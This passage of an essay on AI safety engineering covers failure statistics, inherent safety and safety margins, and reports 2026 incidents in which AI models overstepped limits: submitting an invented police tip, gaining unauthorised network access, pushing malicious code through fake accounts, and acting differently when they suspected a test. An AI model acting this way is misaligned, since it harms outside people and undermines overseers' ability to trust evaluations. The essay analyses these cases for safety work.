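A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000, and the same holds for any other length of time. Even odds of a billion more hours without a failure therefore require observing a billion hours without one first. Experience with similar systems can justify more confidence, but then most of the confidence comes from that experience and not from the test.

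Rare faults also matter more when many people use the same software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If 100,000 hospitals and clinics ran the same software continuously, each of those faults would cause about 20 errors a year.

Testing can still work for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day could meet their standard after about 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second. The hospital agent might be suitable for this kind of fast simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still thought their basic message was valid, but computers had become so fast and cheap that very long simulated tests were feasible. The limit was increasingly whether anyone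 could trust the test itself, including its method of deciding which answers are correct.

### When the test differs from real use

The 3/n figure holds only if each trial is an independent sample from the conditions of use. If a developer writes 600 scenarios and runs each 100 times, it has 60,000 trials. But if the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, those trials contain no more information than 600 would, and they support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 200.

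The conditions must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Changing the software causes a similar problem, because a repair can introduce a new fault. A developer that updates its model every few months can't simply add up the clean trials from all the versions.

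Undetected failures also weaken the result. If testers notice only half of the agent's failures, 60,000 trials with no observed failures support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 instead of below 1 in 20,000.

Unlike a valve or an autopilot, an AI model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of trials and never makes a dangerous mistake in those trials, although it would make some if it took the same tasks to be real. Only the other 5% of trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Out of 60,000 trials that leaves 3,000, enough to support a rate of dangerous mistakes below 1 in 1,000 if none contains one. If the model always suspects a test, no number of trials can show how it behaves when it doesn't.

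Anthropic met this problem when it tested its model Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model often mentioned that it might be in a test, and Anthropic expected that it was aware of the test even when it didn't say so. The tests were also many similar variants of just three scenarios. Anthropic wrote of the results, "we do not trust it to be representative".

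A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally became more compliant when it suspected that someone was evaluating it, according to a news article from the Indian brokerage Upstox. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it was hiding important problems, because the company had improved its tests, studied the model's internal workings and observed real behaviour in pilot deployments. Observing real use is the best of these checks because it avoids the artificial setting of a test. But a pilot is usually small, and a few thousand tasks can't rule out a mistake that happens once in 20,000.

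### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several tests of AI models affected people who were not involved in them. These incidents show what kinds of failure developers and testers had missed, and how long it took to notice them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions or submitted a sensitive form. Some involved US government agency websites. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

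Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip through a Philadelphia police form. The message went to spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days later.

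This failure was unlisted but easy to foresee. Anthropic's instructions banned the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Many webpages have forms, and a model told to perform tasks on those pages will probably fill some in. An analyst using STPA would have asked what happens if the model submits a form when it shouldn't.

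Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a more serious set of four incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

Faulty configuration is one of the most ordinary problems in computing, so this looks like a known failure whose probability people had underestimated, rather than one nobody could have imagined. Noticing it was harder, and Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed some transcripts from models that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case, which dated from January, only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and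 found no further case of similar or worse severity.

That result is reassuring about incidents of the same kind. But Anthropic began the wider search by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would probably have missed any harm a model caused without leaving such signs.

The third example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It gave several models a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in 10 of which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts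 to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The activity began on July 25, according to the AISI paper that Willison (2026) quotes. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. Three days is much shorter than Anthropic's 72 days or seven months, but it would be far too long for a failure that did its damage in minutes.

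Anyone who gives a model a hacking task and a live internet connection could foresee that it might attack someone outside the exercise. AISI compared the incident to one that OpenAI had disclosed on July 21, four days before the activity began. The fake accounts also had a precedent. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program whose maintainer had come under pressure from accounts that were probably fake.

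The model's reasoning is a better candidate for something unforeseeable. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. Few people would have predicted this exact combination, but it was already well known that models could suspect they were being tested.

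Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse because it believed that nobody real would suffer. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Test awareness can therefore bias a result in either direction, and testers can't correct for it by assuming that real conduct is always worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks the situation is simulated. That seems right, since a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

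XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in these tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Only improved training would be a good reason to expect fewer attacks in real use.

None of the three examples was clearly unforeseeable. That judgement is partly hindsight, because almost any accident looks predictable once someone has described it. It may also arise because people mostly search for incidents they can already describe. Still, the examples suggest that developers could gain a lot from better lists and faster detection before they reach the limits of human foresight. The failures weren't rare, either. Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in about one run in five, so a few dozen trials in a sealed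 environment would very probably have revealed the problem.

### Whether a warning about unknown failures is empty

A developer might complain that "there may be failures you haven't thought of" is true of every system and that no test could refute it. If the hospital director can reject the agent for that reason, she could also reject the human staff, who make mistakes that nobody predicted.

The complaint is fair if the director says nothing more. But u, the expected harm from unlisted failures, varies between systems, and people can find evidence about u without knowing what the failures are.

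They can look at how often similar systems have surprised their makers. If someone starts with no idea how often a method of development succeeds, and it has then succeeded in all n of its past uses, the expected chance that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Littlewood and Strigini use this formula to show that a short run of successes is weak evidence. Suppose the developer has released eight versions of the agent, and none showed an unlisted failure in its first year. The chance that the ninth will show one is 1 in 10. If three of the eight had shown one, the chance would be 4 in 10. Both figures assume that the ninth version resembles the others. If it can do things that they couldn't, its developer should expect more unlisted failures than the record suggests. Hospitals have employed nurses for centuries, so the director has a reason to worry less about unlisted failures in her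 staff than in the agent.

Test results can also show how complete a list of failure modes is. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If tests have produced 200 failures, and 12 of these were the only one of their kind, that chance is about 6%. If nearly every failure is the only one of its kind, the list is still far from complete. As with the 3/n rule, the estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use.

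A director can also check the quality of the search by asking whether the developer used a systematic method, whether people who work on hospital wards took part, and what happened when someone else repeated the search. Suppose one team lists 20 failures and another, working separately, lists 15, of which 10 are also on the first list. The first team found two-thirds of the failures on the second team's list, which suggests that it found about two-thirds of all failures, so the total would be about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss failures that are hard to think of. Mylius proposes a similar comparison, in which one or two people at a developer try STPA on a single threat and check the results against the developer's existing analysis.

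Finally, people can ask how much damage the agent could do if it failed in an arbitrary way. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance of an unlisted failure each year. If the agent can change only one patient's prescriptions before a nurse reviews its work, such a failure can kill at most one person, and u is at most 0.02 deaths a year. If it can change the dose limits for all 500 patients in the hospital at once, u could be as high as 10 deaths a year. The director can prefer the first arrangement without knowing what the failure would be. AISI (2026) drew the same lesson from its own incident, writing that test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

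Estimating the possible damage still requires knowing what the agent can reach, and people can be wrong about that too. In the four hacking incidents, the test was meant to have no internet connection, but it had one.

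## Removing a hazard instead of controlling it

If the hospital agent can change the dose limits for all 500 patients at once, its developer can protect the patients by adding software that blocks suspicious changes or by removing the agent's ability to change the limits. The second approach is an example of inherent safety, which is safety gained by removing or reducing a hazard.

### Lessons from Flixborough

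In June 1974, a temporary pipe failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. Tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. The plant held so much cyclohexane because only a small part of it reacted on each pass, and the rest had to go through again.

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, drew a lesson from the disaster in a 1978 article called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He thought engineers should try to avoid large stocks of dangerous material before they looked for better ways of containing them. Engineers now usually list four methods:

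- Minimise: keep less of the dangerous material, for example by working in smaller batches.
- Substitute: use something less dangerous, such as water and detergent instead of a flammable solvent.
- Moderate: use the material in a milder form, such as a cold liquid instead of a gas under pressure.
- Simplify: design a problem out instead of adding equipment to deal with it.

Engineers prefer removing or reducing a hazard to adding protection against it, because protective equipment can break, and staff can neglect it or switch it off. Suppose a tank of toxic liquid leaks once in 1,000 years, and a leak would kill 100 people. An alarm that saves everyone 99 times out of 100 reduces the expected deaths from 0.1 to 0.001 a year. A much smaller tank with no alarm, whose leak could kill only one person, also gives 0.001. But if nobody maintains the alarm and it fails one time in five, the large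 tank's figure rises to 0.02, while the small tank's stays the same.

As with the lifeboats, someone who cares only about expected harm can accept this reasoning. The small tank's advantage is that estimating its expected harm takes fewer assumptions, and that it limits the damage from leaks nobody foresaw.

Engineers usually say "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe", because removing one hazard leaves others and may create new ones. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of an airship without hydrogen. Its gas can't catch fire, but a storm can still bring the airship down. A smaller chemical tank needs more deliveries, and each one puts a lorry full of toxic liquid on the road. A claim of inherent safety therefore has to name the hazard and distinguish removing it from controlling it. New Jersey requires some chemical plants to review inherently safer technology, but it broadened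 the definition to include alarms and procedures, so a plant there can satisfy the definition without removing any hazard.

### What the hazard is in an AI system

The hazard in a chemical plant is usually an identifiable substance, but in an AI system it could be the system's knowledge, its capabilities, its goals, its access to tools and networks, or the fact that nobody understands how it works.

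In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions open to a system). They claim that people could lose control of an AI only if it had all three, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters. Fire similarly needs fuel, oxygen and heat, and goes out if any of them is missing.

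The claim covers only loss of control. A chatbot with no goals and no tools can still tell a person who has both how to make a virus. The harm in question determines which property counts as the hazard and whether removing it helps.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Language models learn dangerous facts from the text they train on. Developers usually respond afterwards, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by trying to suppress the dangerous knowledge. They can also filter these facts out of the text before training. Chemical engineers likewise find it easiest to remove a hazard while they are still designing the plant.

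*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers used a list of terms to find documents related to biological weapons, and their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They tested the models on fairly harmless facts that tend to accompany the dangerous ones. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers saw no loss in performance on unrelated subjects.

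Next they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on chosen examples. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant scientific papers, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo methods that suppress knowledge after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled one of those methods, but it taught the filtered models nothing about weapons. The filtered models had no safeguard for the extra training to damage, which is the advantage engineers expect from removing a hazard.

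But filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Suppressing knowledge in the finished model helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. An agent that can search the web is in much the same position as a model given the passage, because it can find the passage itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could then find it too, so the model may add little. The model could still add a lot if the user can't understand the passage.

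*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and parts of words from training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about a 30th. The filtered model answered health questions correctly far less often, but did no noticeably worse in other subjects, including biology.

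Their choice of stand-in also shows a drawback of the method. A hospital agent without medical knowledge would never explain how to poison someone, but it could not do its job either. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to avoid this trade-off by giving different users different models. During training, they direct much of what a model learns about a subject such as virology or cybersecurity into a small separate module. Switching off the module leaves a model much like one that was never trained on the subject. In one experiment, a single training run replaced five separate ones.

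A virologist could then use a copy of the model that includes the virology module, while a hospital's booking desk used one without it. In Kletz's terms this minimises the hazard, since fewer copies contain it. But the developer still holds the complete model, and anyone who steals it gets the virology module too. Roland and colleagues tested only whether a small amount of fine-tuning would restore the missing ability, and they expect that more would restore some of it.

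Restoring a removed capability can cost very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, which biologists use to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. When the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, their larger models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but not in other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time.

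Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. Both figures leave out the cost of finding suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good text on biological weapons might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which would deter some people. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

Two other findings by Maiwald and colleagues suggest that filtering did not cleanly remove the ability. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, while predictions for the family that includes influenza barely got worse. Also, when the researchers fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins recovered 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's original score, even though they had not supplied any of the withheld data.

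Filtering can therefore remove a hazard from the model a developer releases, but anyone who can retrain the model can put the hazard back. A developer can prevent that by keeping the model on its own computers, but that controls the hazard rather than removing it. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in all three studies that compared sizes, which is encouraging. But the largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and was much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the results can't show whether a very capable model would work out the missing facts for itself.

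### Removing goals

Bengio and colleagues propose removing an AI system's goals instead of its knowledge. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but not act. If asked about a drug, it would estimate the probability that a given dose will harm a patient, with no preference about whether the patient receives it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that the central component, the Predictor, is unlikely to develop goals of its own. The argument depends on two features of training. First, the training data separate facts from claims. If a company claims on its website that a drug is harmless, the Predictor learns that the company made the claim and has to estimate separately whether it is true. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people, including their wish to persuade. Second, training never rewards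 a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, so a Predictor would gain nothing in training by persuading a hospital to buy more computers.

The researchers then consider all the Predictors that training could produce and group them by how well they meet the training objective. They call a Predictor dangerous if its chance of causing a specified harm would exceed a set limit, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. Their main result is

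P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most 1 in a million. Bengio and colleagues do not measure either number, but they argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions.

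C is the weaker point, because accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds them. Defenders answer that training selects for accuracy and not for harm, so any increase in dangerous Predictors would be accidental. That is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that becoming very good at predicting agents doesn't tend to turn a network into an agent. An experiment on a large Predictor would be better evidence than the argument alone. The 2026 paper lists requirements for part of the training process but doesn't provide a method that meets them.

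Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only harm from goals that the Predictor develops by itself, not misuse or ordinary errors. A Predictor trained on too little data about newborns may assign a low probability of harm to a dose that would kill one. The argument also doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025, a user could repeatedly ask the Predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, and then carry out the answers.

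A hospital might turn the Predictor back into an agent without meaning any harm. If doctors read the predictions and order the drugs themselves, the hospital loses much of the labour savings it expected from the agent. If it writes a short program that always orders the dose with the best prediction, it regains those labour savings but has an agent again. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that still needs independent checks and operational controls.

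### Narrow systems and withheld access

A hospital could also replace a general system with a narrow one. A program that only calculates doses can't write phishing emails or hack the payroll. Bengio and colleagues think such systems might be safe even if they pursue goals, as long as their abilities and available actions stay within one field, such as driving.

It is not always possible to train a narrow system directly. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark gave small networks an artificial puzzle in which they had to tell whether 16 particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones. None of the 40 networks trained only on this puzzle learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included four easier puzzles, each with four of the digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. The networks seem to have needed the easier skills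 first.

Developers could instead train a broad network and cut out what they don't want. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often overlapped inside the network. After they removed as much as they could while keeping one skill, a little training could still bring back some of the unwanted skill. An extra stage of training that concentrated the wanted skill in fewer parts separated the skills more cleanly. They call their puzzle "fairly contrived", and note that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that narrow training can fail, but not how often it fails for useful tasks.

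Withholding tools or access is simpler, and the case for it rests more on argument than on experiments. An agent can't send data over a connection that doesn't exist, but making sure that no connection exists is difficult, as Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests showed. Taking out a computer's network hardware removes the hazard, while blocking access in its settings leaves the risk that a wrong setting will put it online. Without the hardware, though, nobody can use the computer for work that needs the internet.

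### Models that people can read

Varshney proposed in 2016 that a machine-learning model is inherently safer if people can understand it, and if it uses only information causally related to the outcome. The hazard he had in mind was that a complex model might rely on a quirk of its training data.

Suppose a model learns from one hospital's records that patients on Ward 7 tolerate higher doses, but only because that ward treats unusually heavy patients. If the model is a short list of rules, a doctor can find and delete the rule that adds 20% to every dose on Ward 7. If it is a large neural network, people may not notice the problem until the model is used at another hospital, where Ward 7 treats children. A developer can avoid the problem from the start by letting the model use weight but not ward number.

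Leaving out the ward number removes a hazard, but making a model readable removes nothing until someone reads it and recognises what is wrong. A rule that gives every patient ten times the correct dose may be easy to read. Varshney counts readability as inherent safety because he defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty, and people are less uncertain about a model they can understand. Under the narrower definition used here, readability is not inherent safety, but it is a good way to find hazards to remove.

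Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude after-the-fact explanations of models too complex to read, since such an explanation isn't the rule the model follows. They accept that readable models may be less accurate on familiar data. Suppose a readable model gets 2% of doses wrong everywhere, while a complex one gets 1% wrong in the hospital where it was trained and 6% wrong in others. A developer who tests only in the first hospital will choose the complex model, which is worse for patients in the other hospitals. If the complex model got only 1.5% wrong elsewhere, insisting on readability would harm patients in every hospital by causing more wrong doses.

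### Proofs of safety

People may be able to prove things about a system even if they can't interpret its internal workings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous systems should have to supply a guarantee with three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

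Some researchers think that tests alone can't give enough confidence that an AI system is safe, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers had a better theory of bridges, the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

For the hospital agent, the specification might be that no patient receives more than the maximum dose for their weight. The world model would describe how an order becomes a dose, and the verifier would check every order the agent could make. Even if the verifier finds a proof that contains no mistake, a patient can still die. A nurse might have recorded the wrong weight, while the world model assumes that recorded weights are correct. A doctor might have given the same drug by hand an hour earlier, which the world model would miss if it leaves doctors out. Or the agent might cancel a drug the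 patient needs, which the specification doesn't forbid.

Dalrymple and colleagues are aware of the problem and want the world model to include doubt about itself. In a simple case, suppose the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved that the system meets its specification over n steps, the chance that it does so in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

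For 10,000 orders and an ε of 1 in a million, that is 99%. If ε is 1 in 10,000, it is 37%. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about hospitals, because it can't be derived from the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write one, because a ward nurse could read the assumption about recorded weights and object to it. They add that an AI could carry out complicated plans against humanity only if the world is predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. But an AI's ability to predict the world doesn't give people a model they can check, and they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing for a range of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them, which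 makes the proof more reliable but much harder to find.

The specification may be harder still. "Never order more than the maximum dose" is easy to formalise, but "never give harmful advice" is not, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts and people disagree about borderline cases. Guarantees are therefore most promising for systems with a limited task. They also don't require developers to remove the hazard, since the AI inside may be as dangerous as before, with a verifier that blocks its harmful actions.

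### Four ways of not helping to make a virus

To see what inherent safety adds, suppose four chatbots have the same expected harm by the best available estimate. The hazard is that a chatbot could help someone make a dangerous virus.

| Chatbot | Why it gives no dangerous help | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | It understands too little biology | A more capable version |
| Well disposed | It knows how to help but declines | An unusual request, or training that alters its disposition |
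| Contained | A separate filter blocks its answers | A gap in the filter, or someone running the chatbot without it |
| Filtered | It never learned the relevant biology | Fine-tuning on the missing data, or documents that supply it |

On the expected-harm view, all four are equally safe. Engineers would call the weak and the filtered chatbots inherently safer, because neither contains the knowledge that makes the others dangerous. The contained chatbot relies on a filter as added protection. It may still be safe enough, as many chemical plants are, but someone has to keep the filter working.

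The weak chatbot is the least useful, and it is safe only because its abilities are limited. That safety will end when the developer improves the product, even if nobody removes a safeguard. The same applies to some Anthropic models. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR attributed their low risk mainly to limited capabilities.

However, the weak chatbot has one advantage over the filtered one. If someone gives both a stack of virology papers, the weak chatbot still can't help, while the filtered one may be able to use them, because filtering removed its knowledge but not its general ability to learn from what it reads.

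### Whether a good disposition counts

The well-disposed chatbot is the hardest to classify. People trust a good nurse with a cupboard full of morphine because she doesn't want to hurt anyone, and they would not call her a controlled hazard. A disposition is also part of the model, so anyone who copies the well-disposed chatbot copies its disposition too, whereas they can copy the contained chatbot without its filter.

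A good disposition can prevent harms that nobody listed. Claude Haiku 4.5 once sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder, and its instructions had not mentioned forms. A model that cared about not misleading the police would not have sent the tip, even without an instruction about forms.

Kletz's third method, moderation, offers some support for counting a model's disposition as inherent safety. Dynamite still contains nitroglycerine, but the nitroglycerine is soaked into an absorbent material, which makes it much less likely to explode when dropped and so inherently safer to handle than the pure liquid. On this view, training a model to be good changes its nature in a similar way.

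A model's safe disposition could also be lost, much as nitroglycerine can seep out of old dynamite. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse. A disposition may also depend on what the model believes, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets after deciding that they were part of a simulation. Even a model with a good disposition can make honest mistakes, just as a kind nurse can.

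Developers also cannot produce a good disposition simply by removing bad examples. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier work by other researchers who filtered toxic and harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen such text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can show without special knowledge.

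The strongest reason not to count a good disposition as inherent safety is that the evidence for it comes mostly from how the model behaves in tests, and a model may behave differently elsewhere. An engineer can confirm that a plant holds no cyclohexane by inspecting the tanks. A developer can at least search the training data for virology, although its filter will miss some. A developer that called its model inherently safe because it behaved well in tests would be claiming the kind of confidence that comes from direct inspection.

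A stable good disposition seems to make a model inherently safer against harm it would start on its own, but not against people who can retrain it, and the developer would have to show that the disposition is stable. Removing dangerous knowledge also protects people when the disposition fails. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a well-disposed chatbot for help making a dangerous virus, and it wrongly agrees to one request in 1,000. Ten people a year would get dangerous help. If the chatbot had also never learned the biology, it would still agree to help those ten, but its answers would be useless.

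### When general ability is the hazard

A critic can object that all of this removes the wrong thing. The danger of an advanced AI comes from its general ability to learn, reason and plan, which is also what people pay for. Similarly, a refinery can't replace petrol with a liquid that doesn't burn, because its customers buy petrol to burn it.

The objection is right about abilities that the task requires. The hospital agent has to know which doses kill to avoid them, and a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix could also find them for a thief. The experiments also give the objection some support. The filtered models could use dangerous facts once someone supplied them, and Michaud and colleagues' networks learned a narrow skill only with the help of broader training.

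But the same experiments show that a developer can remove a particular subject from a model's knowledge and keep most of the rest. The hospital agent needs pharmacology but not virology or the ability to break into computers. The objection is therefore much stronger for a general assistant with web access, which people buy because it can take on almost any task, than for an agent with one job. A refinery can't do without petrol, but it can store less of it and keep it away from houses. Similarly, the hospital can give its agent access to only one patient's prescriptions at a time and no connection to the web. The agent could still order a fatal dose for that patient, and the hospital can control that hazard but not remove it.

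## Safety margins, independent barriers and safe failure

A hospital can't remove all the danger from an AI agent that orders drugs, but it can make the agent's mistakes less likely to hurt patients. It can cap orders well below a lethal dose, have someone else check them, and make the agent stop when something goes wrong. Engineers have long used these methods to protect bridges, trains and nuclear plants, though some transfer to AI more easily than others.

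### A bridge that holds twice its load

Suppose the heaviest traffic a bridge will ever carry weighs 100 tonnes, and engineers build it to carry 200. Its safety factor is 2, the load it can bear divided by the heaviest load it will meet, and its safety margin is 100 tonnes, the difference between the two. Air traffic controllers use a margin when they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. According to Hansson, numerical safety factors probably date from the later nineteenth century, and the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s.

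The extra strength protects against five sources of failure:

1. Heavier loads than the engineers foresaw.
2. Weaker materials than they foresaw.
3. An imperfect theory of how the structure fails.
4. A way of failing that nobody knows about.
5. Human error, for example in the design.

Engineers can often attach probabilities to the first two, because they can weigh lorries and pull steel cables until they snap. But even here they have little data on the extreme cases, which matter most. For example, if cables hold 100 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 tonnes, two common bell-shaped curves, the gamma and the lognormal, would fit the data about equally well. On both curves, about 26% of cables hold less than 90 tonnes. But about 1 cable in 47,000 holds less than 50 tonnes on the gamma curve, compared with only about 1 in 400,000 on the lognormal. Testing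 a few hundred cables can't show which curve is right.

The other three sources are gaps or mistakes in what the engineers know, and snapping more cables won't measure those. An engineer could guess a probability for them, as with the lifeboats on the unsinkable ship, but a safety factor gives some protection without a guess. If traffic is 30% heavier than expected and a design error has made the bridge 25% weaker, the bridge can still carry 150 tonnes against a load of 130, even if nobody foresaw either problem.

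People who define safety as low expected harm can approve of safety factors too. Hansson quotes an engineer, T. L. Zhu, who thought it much more reasonable in theory to design aircraft parts for a target probability of failure. Zhu expected safety factors to remain dominant for a while only because the data needed for that approach were missing.

A safety factor also covers only the kind of failure engineers chose it for. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could withstand the steady push of winds much stronger than the one that destroyed it in 1940. That wind made the deck twist, which the bridge's designers had not considered.

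### Load and strength in an AI system

Safety margins like those bridge builders use work best for AI where a system's actions have a natural scale. If 100 milligrams of a drug is dangerous, the hospital can cap the agent's orders at 50. The cap helps whether the agent misread the patient's weight, misunderstood the drug or was deceived. It has to apply to a whole day's orders, since two doses of 50 milligrams make 100, and it will also block the agent from ordering 70 for a patient who needs it.

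For safeguards against misuse, the load could be the effort attackers put in, and the strength could be the effort needed to get past the safeguards. If skilled testers need 40 hours to extract dangerous help from a chatbot, and its developer expects attackers to give up after 10, the safety factor is 4. But once someone publishes a working trick, the next attacker may need only five minutes. A bridge's safety factor is more stable, because information posted online doesn't suddenly weaken the bridge and the drivers crossing it aren't searching for its weak points.

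A safety margin is even harder to measure for a whole model. A bridge that holds 200 tonnes will also hold 50, so engineers can test it with one heavy load. But Kelly and colleagues found that the best language models sometimes answered an easy question correctly and failed a close variant of it. Passing a hard test therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will pass an easier one, and there may be no single scale on which to measure its load.

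Varshney builds the reserve into training instead. He suggests choosing a model that keeps this quantity small:

the largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

Here h is the model, and θ stands for something the developer doesn't know, such as what kind of patients the model will be used on. R(h, θ) is the model's expected loss if θ is true. R*(θ) is the lowest expected loss any model could have had if its developer had known θ from the start. If the ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ) is 3, the model's expected loss is three times what it could have been. The developer works out each model's highest ratio across the possible values of θ and picks the model for which that is lowest. Varshney also gives a version that subtracts R*(θ) instead of dividing by it, which is analogous to a safety margin rather than a safety factor.

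The two versions can disagree. Suppose the best possible model for adults would get 1% of their doses wrong, and the best possible model for newborns 4%. The developer has three models to choose from:

| Model | Errors on adults | Errors on newborns | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 5 | 16 points |
| B | 2% | 8% | 2 | 4 points |
| C | 3% | 5% | 3 | 2 points |

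If 99 patients in 100 are adults, A has the lowest average error, at 1.19%. B is best by the ratio and C is best by the difference. Where any wrong dose might kill, the difference seems the better guide, because it measures how many errors could have been avoided. The ratio is the same for a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% as for a rise from 1% to 5%, although the second rise adds 100 times as many errors.

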